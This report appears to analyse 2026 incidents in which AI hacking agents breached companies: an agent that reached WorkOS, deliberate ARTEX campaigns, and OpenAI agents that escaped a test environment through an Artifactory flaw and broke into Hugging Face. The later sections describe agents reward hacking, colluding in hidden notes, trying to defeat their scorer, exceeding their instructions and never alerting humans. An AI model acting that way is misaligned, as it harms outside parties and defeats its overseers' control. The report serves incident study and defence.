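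These details are convincing only if the person could not have found them elsewhere. A day has 1,440 minutes, so someone who had only read about a breach would have about a 1 in 3 billion chance of correctly guessing the minute of three visits on known days. The request labels would have been a much weaker test at WorkOS, since they were in the press by 4 November, while the researcher was still in contact with the company. The date of the first access was a better test because WorkOS did not publish it until 6 November. If the researcher's files included requests from 25 October, they contained information that had not yet appeared in the press.

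A close match therefore makes it very unlikely that the researcher invented their role, which would be a strange thing to invent anyway. The public still has to trust WorkOS's report of the match, but WorkOS would have taken a considerable risk by naming the wrong source, because the real intruder could have exposed the error at any time by releasing the data.

### Claims that the match leaves open

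A company's logs contain only what reached its servers. If an agent sent the same requests in each case, the logs would look the same whether it defeated a barrier around its test environment, left through a connection the researcher forgot to close, or was told by the researcher to attack the company. In all three cases, the researcher could also supply files that match the logs perfectly.

The match therefore does not establish that the environment was isolated or that the contact was unintended. The second bulletin can obscure this, because WorkOS writes that its security team and the forensics firm "validated the claim" just after telling the whole story of the benchmark and the escape. WorkOS is more exact in its timeline, where it writes that the firm validated "our attribution", which covers only whose agent it was.

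The researcher may have supplied more than WorkOS has described. A benchmark run normally leaves behind task descriptions, scores and the goal set for the agent. If WorkOS saw these, it has better grounds for its account than the public does. But the researcher could have edited these files or left some out, and WorkOS can't check them against its own copy, as it could with the requests. Records from an outside party, such as the company that supplied the language model, would be harder to dispute.

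The known events could have happened during a benchmark run. An agent that mistook the sales tool for its target might copy every record to look for the hidden text that agents have to find in many benchmark tasks. The five days between the first confirmed access and the bulk retrieval are harder to explain. Evaluators usually limit the time or money an agent can spend on a task, so the gap suggests either an unusually long run or more than one. If there were several runs, the researcher had a chance to notice the problem after the first.

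It is also unclear what the researcher was measuring. WorkOS wrote that the researcher was conducting benchmark evaluations "using ARTEX", wording that Zorz quotes. In that version, ARTEX was the tool used for the evaluation, and the system being tested could have been a language model. Some summaries say instead that the researcher was examining ARTEX itself. The difference affects how much care one would expect, because a researcher trying out an unfamiliar attack tool has reason to expect surprises, while one who has used it many times might have grown used to an environment that had never caused trouble.

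The deletion claim has the least support. WorkOS says the researcher "confirmed" the deletion, and Zorz uses the same verb, but it means only that the researcher said so. Even if an examiner searched the researcher's computers and backups and found no copy, there could still be one on a drive nobody had mentioned.

Some copies of the data might also be outside the researcher's control. If ARTEX sent customer records to an outside model provider, the provider may have stored them for a while, and the researcher could still honestly say they had shared the data with nobody.

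Deleting the researcher's copy was the right outcome for WorkOS's customers, but it may have destroyed evidence. The copy would have shown exactly which records the agent took. WorkOS has not said when the researcher deleted it or whether investigators examined it first.

### Possible meanings of "escaped"

WorkOS wrote that the agent "escaped its isolated testing environment", which suggests that the agent overcame a barrier. In *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, an essay for school technology managers, Miner (2026) argues that talk of escaped AI hides more than it explains. Miner distinguishes agents that exploit a weakness in their containment from agents whose environment people left open by mistake. At WorkOS, somebody may instead have set the target wrongly.

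An agent can defeat a barrier. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its models had left their sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability. If the researcher's agent did something similar, other evaluators who rely on the same barrier need to know. The evidence would include network rules that should have made the connection impossible and records of how the agent got around them. The developer of the faulty software would probably also release a fix. Nobody has publicly linked a fix to this case, but developers often keep a flaw quiet until they have fixed it.

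If the test environment was open to the internet by mistake, as in Anthropic's tests earlier in the year, the firewall rules would show a permitted route out. The agent's records would contain ordinary outgoing requests and no attempt to get past a barrier. Miner advises schools to check the firewall rules rather than rely on a supplier's assurance that a tool has no internet access. The same caution applies here, because the researcher's account is the only public source for the claim that the environment was isolated.

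An agent can be given the wrong target if an operator mistypes an address, or if a made-up name in a task happens to belong to a real company. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists an Anthropic evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly reached a real company whose domain matched a fictional target. If a similar mistake led the agent to WorkOS, its goal or target list would contain WorkOS's address or something that led to it. "Escape" would then be a poor description, since the agent would have followed its instructions to WorkOS.

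A wrong target does no harm in an isolated environment, because the agent can't reach the address. The Anthropic case therefore involved both a matching name and an open connection, and the same could be true of WorkOS. An investigator would need the agent's instructions as well as the network rules, because the rules alone could show the open connection without revealing the faulty target.

Faulty network rules are far more common than agents that defeat a working barrier, so the word "escaped" alone is no reason to think that the researcher's agent defeated one.

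### Undisclosed facts

The researcher and WorkOS have left out much of what an outsider would need to judge the account. Bot Mutiny lists several of these gaps, and the bulletins leave others. The public does not know:

- who the researcher is, or whether an employer was supervising the work;
- which language model the agent used;
- which benchmark it was running, and whether its tasks are public, in which case other people could check them for anything resembling WorkOS;
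- what safeguards the researcher had in place, such as an alert for unexpected connections or a way to stop the agent;
- how the agent got out;
- why it reached WorkOS in particular, since an open connection leads to the whole internet;
- whether anyone was watching the agent between 25 and 30 October;
- whether it entered any other company's systems.

WorkOS could not tell from its own logs whether the agent reached other companies. If it did, some of them may not have noticed.

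Whether anyone was watching ARTEX matters for judging intent. It can work with little supervision, but its operators can also take part. Zorz relays CrowdStrike's finding that a person steered the agents at important decisions in the VAPOR PANDA campaign, so the use of an agent does not show that nobody was guiding it. If the researcher saw customer records arriving and let the agent continue, only the first contact was unintended. If nobody looked for five days, the whole episode may have been unintended, but leaving an attack tool unattended for that long was careless.

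There are good reasons to withhold the researcher's name, which could expose them to lawsuits or harassment, and a detailed description of the escape, which might help somebody repeat it. Neither reason justifies withholding the name of the benchmark or whether the agent defeated a barrier or found none.

### Reasons for belief and caution

The best reason to believe the researcher is that they came forward. Nobody had publicly identified them, and the traces of ARTEX pointed to a tool with many users. A thief who had stolen customer records would gain little by sending the company proof of the break-in. WorkOS has not reported any demand for money.

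The timing makes this somewhat less persuasive. The researcher made contact at least eight days after the first access, when WorkOS had already disclosed the breach and announced that it had hired a forensics firm. Someone who feared being traced might also have wanted to offer an innocent explanation first. But a researcher who had not been watching the agent might have learned of the breach from the bulletin. WorkOS has not said when the researcher found out.

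Coming forward is better evidence against theft than against a deliberate experiment. A researcher who had purposely used an agent against real companies to see what it would do might also have regretted it, deleted the data and called it an escape. No public evidence suggests that this happened, but WorkOS's statement that there was no malicious intent could be just as true if it had. The difference between an accident and an experiment may matter in law.

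The researcher admitted to running the agent that broke into a company and copied its records, and so has an obvious interest in the breach being seen as an accident. WorkOS does too, because an accident worries its customers less than a theft. WorkOS also depended on the researcher for evidence, which gave it a reason not to challenge the rest of the story in public.

On the other hand, WorkOS disclosed its own security failures in the same bulletin, which a company concerned only with reassurance might have left out. This is a reason to trust what it says about its own systems, but WorkOS could not observe what happened on the researcher's side.

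No named expert appears to have publicly disputed the escape account or independently vouched for it. The lack of public disagreement is only weak evidence that the account is true, because outsiders have had nothing to examine.

The researcher could change that while staying anonymous by letting the forensics firm, or another third party both sides trust, inspect the agent's goal, its target list and the environment's network rules, and publish a short finding on each.

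## Deliberate attacks carried out with ARTEX

Security companies had already published three reports on people using ARTEX to break into organisations when WorkOS found an intruder in its sales tool on 30 October. On 7 October, CrowdStrike described a campaign against South Korean financial firms. On 21 October, Microsoft described attacks through the software supplier ConnectWise, and on 29 October CrowdStrike described a large espionage campaign.

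### South Korean financial firms

The Korean attacks ran from late September to early October 2026. By 8 October, at least nine South Korean banks had disclosed attacks or appeared in local reports as targets, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). Shinhan Bank said the attack had compromised the personal information of about 25,000 customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, also reports a breach affecting 40,000 people at Yegaram Savings Bank.

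The known points of entry were supporting systems. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) names two, a service loan brokers use to check on applications and a mobile system bank employees use in their work. Like the WorkOS sales tool, these were programs for staff and business partners, which a company may test less often than its main product.

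*AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that by 22 October, Korean regulators had confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies, which exposed the data of roughly 100,000 people. The FBI estimates that attackers used ARTEX to steal the data of about 67,000 people. The three banks above account for some 65,000 of these if the FBI counted the same breaches. The FBI's figure is the safer one for ARTEX because the regulators' total covers the whole wave of incidents, and CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many organisations this attacker breached.

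A person chose to attack Korean finance, wrote instructions in Chinese for how the AI should work, and asked where criminals sell stolen Korean data. ARTEX did most of the work of finding weaknesses and breaking in. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's counter adversary operations, answered "All of it" when asked in Moon's interview what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do.

Meyers also blamed the banks, saying that "there was no security and poor hygiene on those systems". The two explanations are compatible, because the weaknesses could have existed for years without much consequence if few people had both the skill and the desire to exploit them. A tool that supplies the skill makes those weaknesses more dangerous, but repairing them would still have stopped this attacker.

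The Korea Times reports that the attacker mainly used a DeepSeek model, supplemented by GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. News reports emphasized Anthropic's Claude, but Claude Code evidently ran on other companies' models too. Its presence on the attacker's server therefore does not establish how much of the work Claude did.

CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a single internet address. Coker reports that the server there was running ARTEX and had a publicly accessible folder, which led investigators to a second server holding records of the attacker's AI sessions. This is strong evidence that one operator carried out the attacks CrowdStrike examined.

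The evidence about that operator's identity is weaker. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It cites the Chinese prompts and, less convincingly, ARTEX's Chinese origin, which means little because anyone could download the tool. The questions about selling data support the financial motive. CrowdStrike has not tied the attacker to any known group, and the attacker's identity remains unconfirmed.

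### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

Storm-0940 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group, active since 2021, that it considers aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) links the group to attacks on customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The group had been using ARTEX since at least September against hundreds of organisations in government, defence, energy, finance and other fields.

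ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service keeps copies of the email and documents that customers store in Microsoft 365, so it needs standing permission to access each customer's account. Someone who steals the service's credentials can use that permission to enter many customers' accounts without breaking into each one. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that the attackers used stolen Cloud Backup credentials to do this.

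The group had first tried guessing passwords. Over four days ending on 14 October, it targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations and failed more than 151,000 times, according to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. On 15 October, it turned to ConnectWise's customers. ConnectWise shut down several services on 17 October and began restoring them on 21 October.

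Reports disagree about how many customers the group compromised. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* and Zorz both describe attempted sign-ins to 2,250 tenants, Microsoft's term for the separate areas that organisations have in its cloud services. But the FBI writes that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250.

Kapko quotes Microsoft as saying that ARTEX let the group "reach more than 2,250 tenants", with 2,900 attempted sign-ins a minute. Microsoft did not say how many customers the group compromised, and it cautioned that even a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone viewed or stole data. The FBI credits the tenant figure to another source, which it also cites for break-ins taking under three hours. The finding about break-in times came from Microsoft, so the FBI was probably repeating Microsoft's tenant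 figure too.

The figure of 2,250 is therefore best read as the number of tenants the group tried to enter. Microsoft found further activity by the attackers in multiple customers' environments, so some attempts succeeded, but nobody has published how many.

The rate of 2,900 attempts a minute also needs care, because Kapko gives the same number as the peak rate of failures during the earlier password guessing, which involved only eight organisations. Over the full four days, the 151,000 failures averaged about 26 a minute. According to Greig, nearly 98% of the responses in that campaign came from accounts that had already locked after too many wrong guesses, so this old and simple defence made most of ARTEX's rapid guessing useless.

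Stolen access worked much better. Microsoft wrote that most of the group's targeting failed, but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations", in several cases less than three hours after starting on a target. Arghire (2026) wrote "some environments" instead in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, and without a count, either description could be right.

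Microsoft says the agents did the scanning and the sign-ins and, in some customers' environments, changed credentials and privileged roles. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, from the security company Huntress, describes scripted tools steered by an operator and calls the company's records "consistent with" an attack driven by an AI agent. This gives limited support to the claim that an AI agent was making decisions, because a victim's records show the speed and order of an attacker's actions, and a conventional script can also act fast and in a regular order. The claim depends mainly on Microsoft's account.

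Microsoft linked the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940 because internet addresses that ConnectWise had published matched ones from Microsoft's investigations. Such a match is good evidence that the same people carried out both sets of attacks, but it does not show who employs them. That is a separate judgement about a group Microsoft has tracked for years.

### VAPOR PANDA

The third campaign was the most ambitious. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that has mostly spied on governments, think tanks and energy companies since 2021. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used one ARTEX controller (the server from which an operator directs the agents) against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike considers this campaign separate from Storm-0940's.

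The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists targets including foreign ministries in several regions, the presidency and prime minister's office of a European country, telecommunications companies, and 19 US organisations in fields such as defence, nuclear energy and finance.

Four numbers from this campaign are in circulation.

| Number of organisations | What CrowdStrike counted |
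|---|---|
| More than 200 | All those the group targeted |
| About 140 | Confirmed compromises, plus those it considers likely with moderate confidence |
| 9 | Those where it confirmed that the attackers were active after breaking in |
| At least 12 | Others where the attackers tried passwords or searched for credentials |

The second number comes from *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026). Its headline describes all 140 targets as compromised, but according to the article, CrowdStrike put about 70% of them in this combined category. CrowdStrike has not published how many of the 140 are confirmed, so the firm public evidence covers only nine. The attackers installed a backdoor at each of those nine. CrowdStrike also reports extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

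People guided the agents in these attacks, so the agents were only partly autonomous. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that recovered transcripts contain messages in Chinese, labelled "human instruction", in which an operator told the agents what to do next. At a Greek government body, the operator supplied login material from a 2022 file that the agent might never have found alone, and the agent used it to read mailboxes. According to Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), a person picks the targets and sets the goals, and the language model decides which commands to run.

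ARTEX mainly saved the group labour. Meyers told Kapko that human intruders typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. However, an agent can waste commands, and CrowdStrike has not published a comparison of how much each approach achieves. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. That is roughly a billion English words, though agents often reread the same records at every step. CrowdStrike believes the tool lets a small team pursue more targets but does not change what the group is looking for.

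CrowdStrike could read the transcripts because the controller intermittently exposed its own files. The transcripts are better evidence of how the attackers worked than a victim's logs. The attribution is harder to check. The messages carried Chinese time stamps, which fit an operator working in China, but an operator can fake both the language and the time stamps. Bot Mutiny points out that no government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings by early November.

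### Evidence from outside the security industry

CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Huntress all sell protection against attacks like these, so they have a commercial interest in making the attacks sound frightening. For example, CrowdStrike reported that VAPOR PANDA's operators told their agents to look for computers without its Falcon software, a claim that favors its own product. But these companies also have access to victims' systems that journalists and academics lack. The FBI's notice is only a partial check on their accounts because it cites outside sources for its main figures.

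Some of the story does not depend on them. The Korean banks disclosed their losses, and regulators confirmed the incidents. ConnectWise suspended a paid service, which it had no reason to do over an invented attack. This evidence shows that the break-ins happened, but not whether ARTEX carried them out or who was using it.

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which warns organisations about security weaknesses, has provided more direct evidence about the tool as a victim. Its response team, DIVD CSIRT, lists an attack on the institute "involving AI agents". Bot Mutiny, citing BleepingComputer, reports that DIVD identified the tool as ARTEX and dated the attack to September. The agent went from first access to full control of a system in 12 minutes, sent more than 450,000 requests and used two flaws that were not publicly known. Marchive (2026) writes more cautiously in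 *Artex* that the institute appears to have experienced an attack of this kind.

Wiz found that ARTEX used no new techniques, but the two unknown flaws make this less reassuring, because an organisation can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet. DIVD described the agent as autonomous, which leaves open whether a person chose DIVD as a target.

In one of the Dutch national cyber security centre's own laboratory tests, ARTEX took over an outdated GitLab server in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). GitLab is software for storing and managing code, and the test did not involve breaking into the company that makes it. Outdated servers are easy targets, so the time is weak evidence of how ARTEX would fare against a well-kept one. The price is more worrying, because if other attempts cost about the same, an attacker could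 try 500 neglected servers for €1,000.

### Stolen cloud credentials and flaws in ARTEX

Attackers have also used ARTEX with less planning. Microsoft reported on 5 November, according to Zorz, that unnamed attackers had been using it since August to find cloud credentials that their owners had accidentally published. The agents then entered the owners' accounts and stole more keys, including some for AI services.

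These attackers intended to steal, but they may not have known whose accounts their agents would enter. An operator can give an agent a goal, such as finding working credentials, and leave it to find the victims. An agent reaching a company its operator never named therefore doesn't prove that the contact was accidental.

ARTEX can also endanger the people who run it. In December, *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reported that researchers had exposed security flaws in the tool itself. An operator's copy may hold stolen records, working credentials and notes on other organisations' weaknesses that would be useful to a second intruder. The risk also applies to companies that use ARTEX to test their own systems, as WorkOS now does.

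If someone broke into the researcher's copy of ARTEX before the WorkOS records were deleted, copies might survive elsewhere without the researcher's knowledge. There is no public sign that this happened.

### Why WorkOS looked like another victim

The timing alone made it natural to assume at first that the intruder was hostile. The agent's first confirmed access to WorkOS, on 25 October, came during VAPOR PANDA's 11-day campaign, and CrowdStrike published its report the day before WorkOS discovered the breach. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had seen about 45 attacks with AI agents in September and already 126 in October. Those figures cover all AI agents, not only ARTEX, but they gave WorkOS good reason to think such attacks were becoming common.

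WorkOS also resembled the known victims. It is a software supplier, and Wiz had seen Storm-0940 target other software suppliers to reach their customers' data. The agent had entered through a staff application, as the attacker had at one of the Korean banks. In its notice of 13 November, the FBI listed sales-support systems and legacy services among the neglected systems that ARTEX is good at exploiting. The sales tool fits both descriptions, though the notice came too late to influence WorkOS's first bulletin.

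It was also safer to assume a theft. Treating an accident as a theft caused customers some worry and a few extra checks, but if WorkOS had mistaken a real theft for an accident, customers might have ignored warnings about fraud while a criminal was preparing to use their details.

WorkOS could not easily have corrected the assumption from its own logs. Investigators of the deliberate attacks drew on clues from several places, and only some of those clues distinguish a thief from a researcher.

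| Clue | Where investigators can find it | Could a stray test leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of ARTEX and rapid requests | The victim's logs | Yes |
| Bulk copying of records | The victim's logs | Yes |
| A backdoor for later visits | The victim's computers | Possibly, if the agent's task calls for lasting access |
| An internet address from earlier attacks | The victim's logs, compared with other cases | Unlikely |
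| Instructions to attack this victim | The operator's computers | Only if someone set the wrong target by mistake |
| Questions about selling the data | The operator's computers | No |

The address is the most useful clue a victim has, and it helped Microsoft identify Storm-0940. But it helps only when the attacker is already known. The Korean attacker matched no named group, so an unfamiliar address at WorkOS could have belonged to a new criminal as easily as to a researcher.

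The absence of a backdoor would not have shown whether the break-in was deliberate either. A thief who only wants to copy a customer list has little reason to leave one. Suppose that 98 of every 100 ARTEX break-ins are deliberate and 2 are by stray agents, that half of the deliberate attackers leave a backdoor, and that stray agents never do. Of the 51 break-ins without a backdoor, 49 would still be deliberate.

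CrowdStrike learned what the operators in Korea and in the VAPOR PANDA campaign intended because those operators had left their own servers exposed. WorkOS learned what the operator in its case intended only when that operator contacted the company.

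## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about three and a half months before the WorkOS breach, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This is the best-documented escape from a hacking test. OpenAI published a detailed account of how the agents got out, which nobody has done in the WorkOS case, and let outside investigators read the agents' messages and written reasoning.

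### What ExploitGym measures

OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a known flaw in real software and asks it to turn the flaw into a working attack, which is difficult even for human experts. For example, a photo viewer might crash whenever it opens a certain damaged picture. The crash alone is only a nuisance, but an attacker could use the flaw to design a picture that makes the viewer run a program of the attacker's choosing, which could then read the owner's files. ExploitGym provides the equivalent of the damaged picture and tests whether the agent can create the equivalent of the attacker's picture.

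The agent proves its success by retrieving the usual piece of hidden text, called a flag. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check, in which another AI agent reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the first agent took a shortcut instead of using the intended flaw. In the paper's own tests, with two hours for each task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%).

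Commercial models normally refuse many requests to attack software, and developers add separate filters that block dangerous activity. With these safeguards on, an evaluator can't tell whether a model is unable to carry out an attack or is refusing to. Safeguards can fail, so developers need to know how much harm a model could do if someone bypassed them. OpenAI therefore ran the test without its usual filters and with reduced refusals. Wang and colleagues had also disabled safeguards in their main experiments. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, calls this kind of testing "totally normal".

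But refusals might also stop an agent from attacking an outside company, so once OpenAI had reduced them, it depended much more on the test environment to contain the agents.

### From the test environment to Hugging Face

One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that the research model ran about 95% of the agents involved. The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, and spent six days at OpenAI.

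The test environment had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own servers. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet from 8 July, bypassing a barrier that OpenAI had put there to stop them.

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions or other useful material for their tasks. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, then combined these with flaws in the company's own systems. OpenAI reports that by 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's network in less than 13 hours.

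Hugging Face's second report dates the attack to 9–13 July, according to Fortune (2026), while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. The companies may be counting from different events, since the agents were already setting up outside computers for their use on 9 July.

One of those computers belonged to a customer of Modal Labs, a company that rents out computing power. The customer, who had no part in the test, was running a publicly accessible application for CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. Agents took control of the customer's rented environment and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the application required no login, whereas Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes a weak access key. Modal says the intrusion did not compromise its own platform.

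In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

### How the companies found the source

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

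The attacker's activity log contained more than 17,000 events, too many for people to read quickly, so Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct what had happened. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because the log was full of real attack material, which delayed the investigation. OpenAI had made its own models less likely to refuse for the test. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would normally take days.

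On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet suspect its agents. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and on 20 July asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

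The evidence for the source of this attack is unusually good because each company had found the same credentials in its own investigation before either knew of the connection.

Hugging Face had by then reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said after OpenAI's disclosure that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

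### Earlier breaches of OpenAI's own systems

Agents had also escaped before July. On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed files from the internet that it could not reach, so it attacked Artifactory to try to get them. The attempt failed, but over the following days agents began leaving one another notes there. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet for the first time. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the time it happened.

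A more serious breach followed on 26 June, when agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security alert the next day led staff to the ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working. OpenAI then discovered the extent of the breach, rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again within a day or so.

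The sources agree that agents first got out on 26 May but disagree about which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, a report on a talk by OpenAI researchers at the Black Hat security conference, attributes the May breach to the research model that later took part in the Hugging Face attack. But according to Willison's timeline, drawn from the same talk, OpenAI only started training its "highly persistent" model on 11 June. If that is the model from the July attack, as the description suggests, an earlier model must have caused the May breach.

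OpenAI's technical report fits Willison's timeline better. It describes the July agents as having trained while the notes and the unintended internet access were available, though it does not name the model behind the May breach. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question because OpenAI had limited their investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July.

### How pursuit of a score led to a break-in

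Developers train models partly by giving them tasks, scoring the results and strengthening whatever behaviour scored well. If a model gets a good score through a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, training strengthens the shortcut. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded it for a correct answer.

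Such a model might attack an outside company without wishing to harm anyone. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving a task honestly and a 5% chance of finding the answer on someone else's computer, where it shouldn't look. Honest work gives the better expected score. But if the task is impossible to solve honestly, the 5% chance is the best one available. The score has no deduction for harming the computer's owner, so that harm doesn't affect which option scores best.

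ExploitGym unintentionally contained many such tasks, because some flaws can crash a program but never give an attacker control of it, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes to one another. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. Both findings support the view that agents turned to cheating when honest attempts failed.

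The agents also encouraged one another. OpenAI had meant to keep them separate, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Some agents gave up their own chance of a good score to gather information for the others, so the pursuit of individual scores can't fully explain their behavior. OpenAI had trained its models to work together on some tasks and believes this habit carried over.

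In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary of the later investigation's findings, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a general way to cheat, which let them work out the flags without carrying out the attacks.

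But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check on how they had obtained each flag. They spent most of their effort trying to get past that check, and many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI had not switched the check on, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without breaking into anything.

Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. Most had several reasons for joining.

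| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Useful credentials or computers | 66 |
| Exploration in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are approximate. The investigators had more material than they could read, so they relied on AI agents to sort it and did not check the classifications in detail. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the investigators don't believe the model deceived them but have no way to confirm it.

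The agents had no wish to harm, but they often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. The transcripts, which investigators described in late August, contradict a late July report in Fortune that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, saying this would be manipulation. These objections rarely changed what the agents did, and the investigators found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human.

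Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That is compatible with the transcripts, since an intruder searching for something specific may still take care not to cause damage.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

The word "rogue" appeared in many headlines about OpenAI's models. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the models developed malicious goals of their own.

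Others rejected the word altogether. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told the same magazine that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it." Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune (2026) that the models had found an unexpected way to reach their goal but had never departed from it. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley of Loughborough University compared them to a dog that runs to the park to fetch a ball because somebody left the garden gate open.

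These critics spoke in July, and the evidence published in August favours Hobbhahn. The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. An agent that broke into Hugging Face was still pursuing a high score, but it was disobeying its instructions, not simply doing what it was asked. The agents also had to find an unknown flaw to get through the gate, so OpenAI had not left it open in July. The critics and Hobbhahn agree that there was no malice, and nothing in the published transcripts suggests that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face.

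One objection to "rogue" is that it takes attention away from the people who ran the test. Stephen Casper of Harvard University told Scientific American that the test appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Saxe thought OpenAI should probably have cut the environment off from the outside world completely. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a possible "breakaway hacking incident" and that the attack left its staff "unsurprised". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws mostly old lessons from the case, such as isolating any computer that runs untrusted code.

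OpenAI's later disclosures largely support this criticism. The company could not have patched a flaw that nobody knew about, but by 5 July it knew that agents had taken over Artifactory. Two days later it restarted the same kind of test, with agents still connected to a rebuilt copy of Artifactory. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

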